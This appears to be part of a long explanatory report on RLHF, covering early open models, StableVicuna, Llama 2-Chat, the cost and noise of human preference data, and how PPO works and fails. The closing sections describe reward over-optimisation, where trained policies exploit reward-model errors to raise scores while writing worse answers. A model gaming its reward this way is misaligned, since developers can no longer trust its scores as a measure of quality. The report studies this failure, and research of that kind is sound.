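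These papers also discuss fear of harm, but as a reason to withhold a model entirely or restrict who can have it. Black and colleagues wrote that it was the main reason other groups gave for keeping large models private. They replied that outside researchers would use open models to prevent harm, and that the companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale damage than a random individual. Meta was more cautious and limited the largest OPT model to researchers under a non-commercial licence, so that people would study its limitations before anyone used it commercially. Neither group argued that leaving out preference tuning would make a release safer. That argument would have contradicted InstructGPT's developers, who had presented tuning as a way to reduce harmful output.

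### Releases tuned by imitation

Some of these base models had tuned versions within a year or so. BigScience released BLOOMZ, Meta released OPT-IML, and Google released Flan-T5, built on its older T5 model. All three were tuned only to imitate examples from large collections of academic tasks, without any preference data.

This kind of tuning took little computing power compared with pretraining. BLOOM's pretraining used 366 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning that produced BLOOMZ used 13 billion, or 3.6% as many. Le Scao and colleagues found that performance stopped improving after 1 to 6 billion tokens. Judging by InstructGPT, preference tuning didn't need much computing power either, so the cost of computing is unlikely to have stopped BigScience or Meta. Finding and paying people to judge answers, and getting reinforcement learning to work, are more likely obstacles.

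Touvron and colleagues compared several models on MMLU, a test made up of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Tuning | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | None | 26.1% |
| OPT-IML-Max, 30 billion | Imitation on tasks | 43.2% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11 billion | Imitation on tasks | 55.1% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | None | 63.4% |
| LLaMA-I, 65 billion | Imitation on tasks | 68.9% |

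Imitation raised the OPT model's exam score from near chance to well above it, and raised LLaMA's by 5.5 points. But exam scores are a poor guide to whether people will like a model's answers, as OpenAI had found when it compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 tuned on similar tasks. By the end of 2022 anyone could download a large model that was good at following the instructions in academic tests, but no large open model had been trained on preferences as InstructGPT had.

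### The plan for an open InstructGPT

CarperAI was set up to build one. Its founder, Louis Castricato, had been researching preference learning at EleutherAI and had noticed that nobody in open-source AI was trying to build anything like InstructGPT. He started the lab in spring 2022. In October it announced that it would train a large model with RLHF and release it openly, together with a group of partners:

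- EleutherAI and Multi, a start-up working on automation, would train the model.
- Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop, which made software for adapting models, would help collect the human feedback.
- Hugging Face would host the finished model and help to build demonstrations and evaluation tools.
- Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, would provide the supercomputer.

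In *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, Habib, Humanloop's chief executive, gives the model's intended size as 70 billion parameters. The partners would train it from scratch and make it "Chinchilla-optimal", which means choosing the amount of training text that gives the best performance for a fixed amount of computing power. The accounts differ somewhat on who was in charge. Habib describes CarperAI as a subsidiary of Stability AI and expects it to train the model itself, while CarperAI called itself a lab within EleutherAI and left the training to EleutherAI and Multi. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reported that Stability AI had announced $101 million in new funding that same week. CarperAI was also looking for volunteers, according to The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative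 to GPT-3*.

CarperAI justified the project by arguing that developers either kept their tuned models private or offered them only through an API, a paid service that lets customers send prompts but not download the weights. This made the models much less valuable to academics, hobbyists and small companies. With the weights, these groups could do research on a tuned model and build on it.

The lab also argued that RLHF was essential for making a model safe enough for public use, and that it "dramatically" reduced risks such as misinformation and social bias. This claim went beyond the evidence, since InstructGPT's results on truthfulness were mixed. But it made safety, usually a worry about open release, a reason to release tuned models. CarperAI thought that if developers were going to release large models anyway, they should release tuned ones.

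The week before the announcement, CarperAI had released trlX, an RLHF library that it described as the first public implementation able to train models with billions of parameters. If that is right, anyone who wanted to tune GPT-J, OPT or BLOOM with RLHF when they came out would have had to write much of the software themselves. The lack of public code is a weaker explanation for LLaMA, which appeared four months after trlX and came from a company with plenty of engineers. None of the base models' developers gave the lack of code as their reason.

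### What CarperAI delivered

StableVicuna, which Stability AI and CarperAI released in April 2023, came closest to the promised model. Like that model, it was open and trained with RLHF, but it differed from the plan in almost every other respect.

| | Plan of October 2022 | StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 billion parameters | 13 billion |
| Starting point | A new base model trained from scratch | Vicuna, an existing chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA |
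| Human preferences | Collected with Scale AI and Humanloop | Taken from three existing datasets |
| Access | Open source | Non-commercial, and only with LLaMA's weights |

StableVicuna seems to have replaced the larger model, but this is an inference. In its announcement, Stability AI doesn't mention the October plan or credit Scale AI or Humanloop. It thanks Duy Phung of CarperAI for training StableVicuna. No 70-billion-parameter model seems to have followed, and the partners don't appear to have explained why. Stability AI's own language models were much smaller at the time. Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, noted that the first two had 3 and 7 billion parameters, with versions of 15 and 30 billion on the way.

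CarperAI trained StableVicuna in the same three stages as InstructGPT, using trlX for the reward model and PPO. The example conversations for fine-tuning came partly from volunteers in the OpenAssistant project and partly from OpenAI's models. For the reward model, CarperAI used about 7,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, 161,000 from the AI company Anthropic and 349,000 from Stanford. The Stanford set, about two thirds of the total, covers questions on subjects from cooking to philosophy and records which replies groups of people preferred. People made all these comparisons before StableVicuna existed, so unlike InstructGPT's labellers, they never judged answers from the developer's own models.

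CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B* is unusually open about the training method, naming the datasets and listing the settings, including an initial KL penalty of 0.1. But CarperAI published only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, presumably because it had no right to distribute Meta's model. To use StableVicuna, people had to apply to Meta for LLaMA and then run a script that added the differences to LLaMA's weights. CarperAI said it had not studied how the tuning affected toxicity, although safety had been one of its main arguments for building an open tuned model.

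Stability AI's announcement of StableVicuna is the clearest statement from the time of the practical barriers. The company said that most open chatbots stopped at instruction tuning because RLHF was complex, and that StableVicuna was made possible by trlX and by preference datasets that had only recently become easy to get. This is good evidence that data and code mattered to a small team in 2023. Extending the explanation to earlier base models means guessing at other developers' motives, and it conflicts with the reason Meta's researchers gave for OPT.

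### Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023 Meta released a large tuned model itself. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, alongside versions tuned for conversation, called Llama 2-Chat. The largest was the size that CarperAI had planned. Meta tuned the chat versions with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF to make their answers helpful and safe, as *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Meta also allowed most companies to use the models commercially, which it had not done with LLaMA.

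Meta released Llama 2-Chat only five months after LLaMA. It could evidently do preference tuning at this scale once it made that a goal, which supports the view that it left its earlier models untuned by choice. However, collecting enough human judgements may also have taken time.

The release let outsiders run a large tuned model on their own machines, train it further, and compare it with its base model. But Meta didn't publish the human preference data, so other developers couldn't repeat the tuning.

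## Why is human preference data costly, and why is so little of it published?

When Meta released Llama 2-Chat, it withheld the preference data, which contained more than 1.4 million human comparisons and probably cost several million dollars. Much of the expense is reading time, because a labeller has to understand two answers before choosing between them. Developers also need many labels because labellers often disagree, and old comparisons become less useful as training changes the model. A developer that has paid for this data may not have the right to publish it, or may not want competitors to have it.

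### The price of one comparison

Comparing two answers can take several minutes because the annotator has to read both. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI had contractors compare answers that a model had put together from web pages, and each comparison took about 10 minutes on average. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports about 7 minutes for a choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Some comparisons are much quicker, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair.

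Prices vary even more than times. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives 10 to 70 cents per pair. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports a cost of $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or 36 cents each, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents from Google's list price for classifying text, but left out the cost of training labellers or hiring experts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a label from a language model at less than a cent.

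Wages and difficulty explain much of this range. At $8 an hour, roughly what annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023) earned in Beijing, seven minutes of work costs about 93 cents. At $40 an hour it costs $4.67, before the vendor's charges. Developers increasingly need more expensive labellers, because a person with no training in chemistry or programming can't tell which of two plausible answers is correct. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code.

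Developers can get more preference pairs from each reading. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank up to nine answers at a time, but the resulting pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. In the study of text spans, annotators also marked the passages they disliked, and a language model helped turn each mark into an extra pair. This took only 9% longer and produced about ten pairs instead of one, though these also came from a single person's reading of two answers.

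### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Developers can recruit labellers themselves, but many buy comparisons from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which find and manage the workers. In his textbook, Lambert describes how a purchase usually goes, and in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* he recounts buying data for the first time at Hugging Face.

The developer first has to find a vendor willing to take the job. Vendors can organise a limited number of workers, so they favour large budgets and famous customers, and a new organisation may wait a long time. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract buyers. Lambert reports that some vendors did not deliver promised data until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

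Once they have a contract, the two sides agree on instructions for the labellers. These can run to many pages, because they have to settle what "better" means in awkward cases. In *BeaverTails*, the researchers and annotators disagreed about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless, and about how an assistant should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers concluded that their criteria were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed them.

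Vendors also schedule labellers weeks ahead in popular fields such as mathematics and coding, so a developer whose model isn't ready cannot simply postpone the work. By the start date, the developer needs a working model for the labellers to use, software for training on their choices, and tests that can detect an improvement.

The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks mostly to find mistakes in the instructions and the labelling, and expects to discard a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert estimates that a small contract of this kind costs about $500,000. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, including the ones the developer discards.

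Hugging Face paid for six weeks of preference data and saw no meaningful gains on its tests. Its team had not done this kind of training with human preferences before, and in the last weeks it was still collecting comparisons of answers from models it didn't trust. In Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast interview, Lambert adds that many of the pairs compared two bad answers and the team was unsure whether it could use them. A developer without a working training process can therefore spend its whole budget and learn mainly how to do better next time. A grant to cover the labels would not have solved this problem for the volunteers and academics who released the early base models.

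Example answers for supervised fine-tuning are easier to buy. A good human-written answer can train any base model, so it doesn't matter much if it arrives a month late.

### Why old comparisons go stale

Preference data goes out of date faster because labellers judge the answers of a particular model. Suppose an early model makes obvious factual mistakes in half its answers. Labellers will usually choose the answer without the mistake, and a reward model trained on their choices will become good at detecting such mistakes. After some reinforcement learning, the language model rarely makes them. Its answers now differ in subtler ways, such as whether an explanation leaves out an important exception, and the reward model was trained on few comparisons of this kind. The reward model's scores are therefore least reliable for the answers that the improved model writes.

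Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, which compares answers from the model in training or a recent version of it. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on answers from the latest model. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning, and trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had similarly given labellers a newly trained model roughly every week for about five weeks, and collected 22,000 comparisons of these models' answers.

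The comparisons also become harder as the model improves. In the later batches Meta paid for, labellers increasingly said that one answer was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the labellers' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for these near-ties, where guessing would score 50%.

It is still uncertain how much developers need fresh comparisons. Lambert believes on-policy data is important but says the need for it is not well documented. Meta mixed its own comparisons with public datasets, whose answers came from other sources, and saw no harm. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons used answers from 17 models, none of them a Llama model, yet training Llama 3.3 70B on them produced strong reward models. So comparisons that are old or come from other sources can be a useful starting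 point. The evidence for needing new ones is strongest when a developer wants to keep improving the same model over many rounds, as Meta did.

### What Meta's comparisons probably cost

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, and the last three made up 45% of the total. Even at two minutes per comparison, the final batch would take more than 200 people a week of full-time work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, Meta's dataset would have taken at least nine years.

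Meta has not published what it paid for its roughly 1.4 million comparisons. They would have cost $1.4 million at $1 each, or $14 million at $10 each. The range is this wide partly because a quoted price may cover either a single comparison or a whole conversation containing several. Meta's dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, so if labellers made one comparison per turn, the dataset came from about 364,000 conversations. At $10 per conversation, it would have cost about $3.6 million.

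Lambert first estimated that Meta spent $20 million to $30 million, but he had mistakenly applied a price per prompt to every turn. He gave Latent Space a corrected estimate of $6 million to $8 million, or $4 to $6 per comparison. He thinks the true figure may be higher, since Meta probably also bought other data and threw some away. The corrected estimate is an informed guess, but it fits the prices people report for careful work.

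Meta also used about 1.5 million free comparisons from public datasets, slightly more than it bought. However, about a million of these came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and each covered a single question and answer. The comparisons Meta paid for covered longer conversations, and the labellers followed Meta's own guidelines and judged answers from its latest models.

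### Does human data cost more than computing?

Lambert estimates that Llama 2's labels cost somewhat more than the computing power to train it, which he puts at $3 million to $6 million. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the cost of computing for six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

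The two totals cover very different things. The labelling revenue comes from all the companies' products and customers, including customers unconnected to the six models. Scale AI also labels images, and language model developers buy example answers and evaluations as well as preferences. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model, excluding failed runs, experiments and spending on data centres. Lambert says developers make tens or hundreds of runs for each one they report. Most of those are presumably small, but if developers' total computing bills are more than 3.1 times the cost of their final runs, computing is the larger expense even if all the labelling revenue came from these six models.

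Vendor revenue does leave out the wages of annotators whom some companies employ directly, so it understates spending on human data, but probably not by enough to make the comparison valid. Unlike Zhu and Kang, Interconnects argued that developers could still see human data as cheap next to their spending on GPUs.

Zhu and Kang also discuss two individual models, but these examples depend on an assumed price. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At $100 per example, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. At about $5 each, which Meta may have paid per comparison, they would have cost $700,000, or 1.4 times as much as the computing. A checked solution to a hard problem may well be worth $100, but that is a poor guide to what a preference comparison costs.

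The general conclusion is more convincing for small groups. A group that downloads a base model doesn't pay for pretraining, and tuning takes comparatively little computing power, so even a modest order of labels can be its largest expense.

### How noisy are the labels?

Developers would need fewer comparisons if each one were reliable. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, compared with 50% for random choices, is typical. The outside labellers on the same project agreed 77.3% of the time, and agreement was 73% in *WebGPT*, 72% in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and 69 to 70% in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*.

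A simple model shows what these figures could mean for a single label. Suppose each pair has a truly better answer, and each labeller picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 73%, solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

So each labeller picks the better answer about 84% of the time. Anthropic's early data looks worse, since its researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the workers were right about 69% of the time. But the 63% figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unusually hard.

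The assumption that every pair has a better answer may be wrong. Agreement would also be 73% if all labellers made the same choice on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, because half of the remaining 54% would match by chance. In that case the labellers would be making no mistakes, and they would disagree only on pairs where the two answers were equally good or the choice was a matter of taste.

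Asking more people helps distinguish these explanations. When OpenAI took the majority choice of three labellers in its summarisation study, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It should rise to about 78% if labellers and researchers all make independent mistakes, and stay at 72% if people choose at random wherever they disagree. The result is much closer to the first prediction, which suggests that labellers share a preference but often choose against it by mistake. But this is one study of summaries, and people may agree more about what makes a good summary than about what makes a good joke or good political advice.

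Mistakes of this kind make preference data more expensive. If labels are right 84% of the time, a developer needs more than twice as many of them to estimate how often one model beats another with the same precision as perfect labels would give. Paying three people to judge every pair would make the majority right about 93% of the time, but it would triple the price.

NVIDIA took this route for HelpSteer2, with Scale AI assigning three to five annotators to every pair (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The researchers kept the three most similar judgements on each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% of the remainder that were ties. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Part of this rise is automatic, because the researchers discarded disagreements. The filtering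 left 7,118 usable pairs, so NVIDIA needed roughly four to seven judgements for each pair it kept.

Closer supervision can also raise labellers' agreement with the researchers. During the *BeaverTails* project, it rose from between 60 and 70% to around 90% over two months. But labellers who reach 90% have mainly learned what the researchers want, which may differ from what users want. Anthropic instead largely let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a larger and more varied dataset would make up for the lower agreement.

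A large number of comparisons can represent the tastes of very few people. When Anthropic reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had supplied some 80% of its data. Five contractors supplied about half of the data for *WebGPT*.

### The public datasets

Anthropic published its human preference comparisons as HH-RLHF, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a second early dataset, built by volunteers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the most important recent additions. All of these datasets have permissive licences that allow commercial use.

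| Dataset | Comparisons | Who made them | Licence | Are the labellers' instructions public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 162,000 | Workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | MIT | Yes, but brief, since workers used their own judgement |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | About 7,000, as used for StableVicuna | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 | Yes, in full |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 without ties | Scale AI annotators, three to five per pair | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |
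| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 including ties | Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries or regions | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |

Together these come to about 217,000 comparisons, less than a sixth of what Meta collected for Llama 2. But size is a poor measure of their value. Wang and colleagues cite tests of reward models on difficult pairs, where one answer is good and the other is better. Models built on Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% after training on HH-RLHF or OpenAssistant, and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, which began as ratings of individual answers. NVIDIA was testing its own dataset, but the difference is large, and HelpSteer2 is far smaller than HH-RLHF. The older datasets also contain simpler questions, and their answers come from much weaker models.

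HelpSteer3 covers more of what people now use assistants for, with a fifth of it in languages other than English and another fifth about code. But it has only 4,918 comparisons on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which is not many for training a model to judge expert answers in all those fields.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects preferences from visitors to its website, who ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer. These votes cost far less than hired labour. But Arena cannot guarantee that voters read carefully or judge by the same standard, and publishing their conversations raises problems that paid data can avoid.

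### Why developers keep the data

Vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to publish the preference data they buy, sometimes in the small print. Vendors have a motive to forbid it, since a company that can download such data has less reason to buy it. They also tell customers that they don't reuse data between contracts, so different developers may each pay for similar labels.

The terms are evidently negotiable, because NVIDIA bought comparisons from Scale AI and published them. But a developer has to plan for publication before it collects anything. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues took questions from two public collections with open licences. They used answers only from models licensed for commercial use, which required a special agreement with Mistral for two of them. They also replaced ChatGPT's replies in longer conversations and removed unsafe material and personal information.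 A team that considers publication only after collecting its data may find that it lacks the rights to some part of almost every conversation.

Privacy is a serious obstacle when the prompts come from real users. OpenAI told the customers whose prompts it used for InstructGPT that it might train models on their data, which is not the same as having permission to publish it. It filtered out personal details, but such filters can miss some, especially in long or unusual messages. According to Lambert, Arena's team wanted to release its preference data but worried about legal liability and had few people to check the data. That was in early 2024, when the project was still small.

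Privacy explains much less about why Meta withheld Llama 2's preference data, because Meta's annotators wrote the prompts themselves. Some of the answers might have been embarrassing or dangerous to publish. More than half of Meta's safety comparisons included at least one unsafe answer, and in 35% of them both answers were unsafe. But unsafe answers needn't prevent a release, since Anthropic published a large set of comparisons in which workers had deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. They also wouldn't explain why Meta withheld its data on helpfulness.

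Commercial value is the more likely explanation, although Meta has not given its reasons. A rival with the data could skip months of work, and the labellers' choices would also reveal Meta's priorities and the weaknesses of its models. Collecting preferences can also be a business. Lambert reports in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of when it began offering paid comparisons to companies. This gives Arena a strong reason to be careful about what it releases.

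Preference data loses value with time, which weakens the case for keeping it secret. Lambert guesses that outsiders would find only 20 to 40% of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons useful. If old batches are worth little to the company that bought them, it would lose little by releasing them. Researchers could still use them to study how labelling shaped a model's behaviour, even if they were useless for training a new one. Companies have rarely released such data. NVIDIA may be an exception because it sells the chips that other developers use for training, and so gains from their work.

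Even the instructions given to annotators tend to stay private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them. Lambert recovered the copy that is now available.

### Has any open model published everything?

Lambert writes in his textbook that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture on preference data, he says more cautiously that "very few" have. The difference in wording matters because several projects come close.

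NVIDIA's assistant is the most capable. NVIDIA used its HelpSteer2 data to train a reward model, then used that model to tune a 70-billion-parameter assistant. It released the data, the guidelines, the reward model and the assistant's weights. In October 2024 the assistant had the highest score on Arena Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests. But NVIDIA started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned with its own unpublished preference data.

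OpenAssistant used neither a vendor contract nor private instructions. Its volunteers worked from public guidelines, and the researchers found that assistants trained on the resulting conversations largely followed those guidelines in their answers. A model tuned only on OpenAssistant's preferences would be a direct counterexample to the stronger claim. StableVicuna comes close because all its human comparisons were already public, but its weights were less open than its data.

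Other projects have published a good deal about their methods. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes its two annotator guides and its rule for accepting labels in enough detail for another team to attempt something similar. The researchers checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They withheld the vendor's name to keep the paper's review anonymous.

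"Very few" is therefore a safer claim than "none". "None" is true only if "open model" excludes research models with restricted weights and "fully open" covers every earlier round of tuning, including rounds by another company. Under those definitions, none of these projects gives outsiders both a strong modern assistant and all the human judgements that shaped it.

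## Why is preference optimisation hard to run and to reproduce?

PPO is hard to run and to reproduce because it keeps several large networks in memory at once and has many settings, some of which published papers leave out. A small mistake can ruin a run, and even a smooth run can produce answers that the reward model scores higher but that read worse. DPO is simpler, but it seems to depend more on the starting model and the data, and researchers disagree about whether it works as well as PPO.

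### One step of PPO

PPO repeats one short procedure thousands of times. The numbers below come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a public reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 study on summarising Reddit posts.

1. The model in training, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, writes an answer to each of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and returns one score.
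3. The training program subtracts a KL penalty for every token. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 60% and the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gave it 30%. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.035.
4. The program estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better or worse the answer went from there than expected. The expectation comes from a value network, which predicts at every point in the answer how much reward is still to come.
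5. An optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also adjusts the value network to improve its predictions.

The fourth step is needed because the reward model gives one score for a whole answer, while the optimiser changes the probabilities of single tokens. The usual formula starts from the surprise at each token:

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

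A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the token's reward, which is the KL penalty alone for every token except the last, where the reward model's score is added. V_t is the value network's prediction before the token. If the prediction rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and there is no penalty, δ is 0.5. With λ at 0.95, the δ from ten tokens later counts for about 60% as much as the current token's δ.

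For the update, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, PPO gains nothing by raising it above 12% in this step. The limit matters because Huang and colleagues passed over each batch four times before discarding it and having the policy write new answers. Their full run took a million answers, or about 1,950 batches.

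### How much memory it takes

Training updates the policy and the value network but leaves the reward model and the reference model fixed. A common training method needs 16 bytes of memory for each trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A fixed parameter needs only 2 bytes. With 7 billion parameters in each network, the two trained networks need 224 GB for these values and the two fixed ones need 28 GB, a total of 252 GB.

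| Network | Job | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Value network | Predicts the reward still to come | 112 GB | Not needed |
| Reward model | Scores the answers | 14 GB | Not needed |
| Reference model | Supplies the starting probabilities | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB | 126 GB |

These figures exclude activations (the intermediate results a network stores while it computes) and the memory needed to generate text. An H100, a common training GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so PPO needs at least four and DPO at least two.

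Even eight GPUs may barely be enough in practice. Huang and colleagues had eight H100s, but for their largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, they had to move the reference and reward models into ordinary computer memory. Their software split the gradients and optimiser data among the GPUs but kept a full copy of the weights on each. By the same arithmetic, the four networks would have filled about 79 of each GPU's 80 GB before any activations were stored.

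The value network is the obvious component to remove. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises PPO for its sensitivity to settings and for the extra computation this network requires. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes, often omits it. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the others'. Omitting the value network cuts the total from 252 GB to 140 GB, but the policy still has to generate new answers throughout training.

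### Reproducing OpenAI's summaries

Huang and colleagues say outsiders had found OpenAI's RLHF hard to reproduce because small code details can make training unstable, answers to general instructions are hard to judge, and each run takes a long time. They chose summarisation because summaries are short and their faults are easier to see. They trained Pythia models (EleutherAI's open base models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's published human summaries and comparisons, using four random seeds for each size. They list 25 implementation details, several of which show how an ordinary programming choice can go wrong.

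Padding can prevent a model from learning when to stop. Programmers pad short texts to a common length with a filler token, and many use the end-of-text token for this. Training ignores filler, so it also ignores the end-of-text token that marks where a text really ends. The model never learns to write that token and often keeps writing after it should stop. Using a separate filler token fixes this.

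The reward model was trained using only its output at the final end-of-text token, so its outputs at other tokens are meaningless and, in practice, almost always negative. If the policy fails to finish an answer, the program gives it a fixed score of −1. This ensures a usable score and also encourages short, complete summaries.

Dropout is another source of error. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which often helps in supervised learning. In PPO, it would change a token's probability between calculations even if the weights stayed the same, distorting both the KL penalty and the ratio ρ. Huang and colleagues turned it off.

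Most of their advice is based on reasoning like this or on OpenAI's code, but they did test reward whitening, an optional rescaling of the rewards within each batch, by training with and without it. Summaries were shorter and won fewer comparisons with whitening, but it made little difference among summaries of similar length.

The reproduction worked. GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones almost 80% of the time, and larger models did better, as OpenAI had found. The models of the two larger sizes also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, though their size gave them an advantage. But two of the four runs with the smallest model failed, with summaries rated above the human ones less than 20% of the time, even though all four runs used the same code and settings.

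Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of three settings by adding them one at a time to a basic version of PPO. The settings were rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard range, using a batch larger than the original 64 answers, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems.

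| Training | Dialogue: reward score | APPS, introductory problems: solved within 5 attempts | CodeContest: solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

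Basic PPO achieved almost all of the improvement on dialogue but made the coding model much worse. A team that tested its PPO implementation only on dialogue would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

The two failed summarisation runs did well on PPO's objective, earning higher reward than the other small models even after the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues found that one had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The KL divergence from the starting model was about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. A weak reward model may partly explain the failures, since the smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger sizes.

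This failure, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent, is called reward over-optimisation. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

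The proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects one, with no further training. In the best-of-n formula, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. At a divergence of 9, or about 22,000 answers, the score has dropped to 0.75. The researchers chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction with 60,000.

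Random errors in the reward model don't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any rise in the proxy score is real. The gold score should therefore keep rising, at half the rate of the proxy score. Because it fell instead, the proxy must have had some larger errors that optimisation could exploit.

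Reward models improved with size and with more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, so a team can't easily make up for a small dataset with more computing.

The KL penalty made little difference to the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early, so it still prevents the worst damage if the developer sets it to the right strength. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their other settings.

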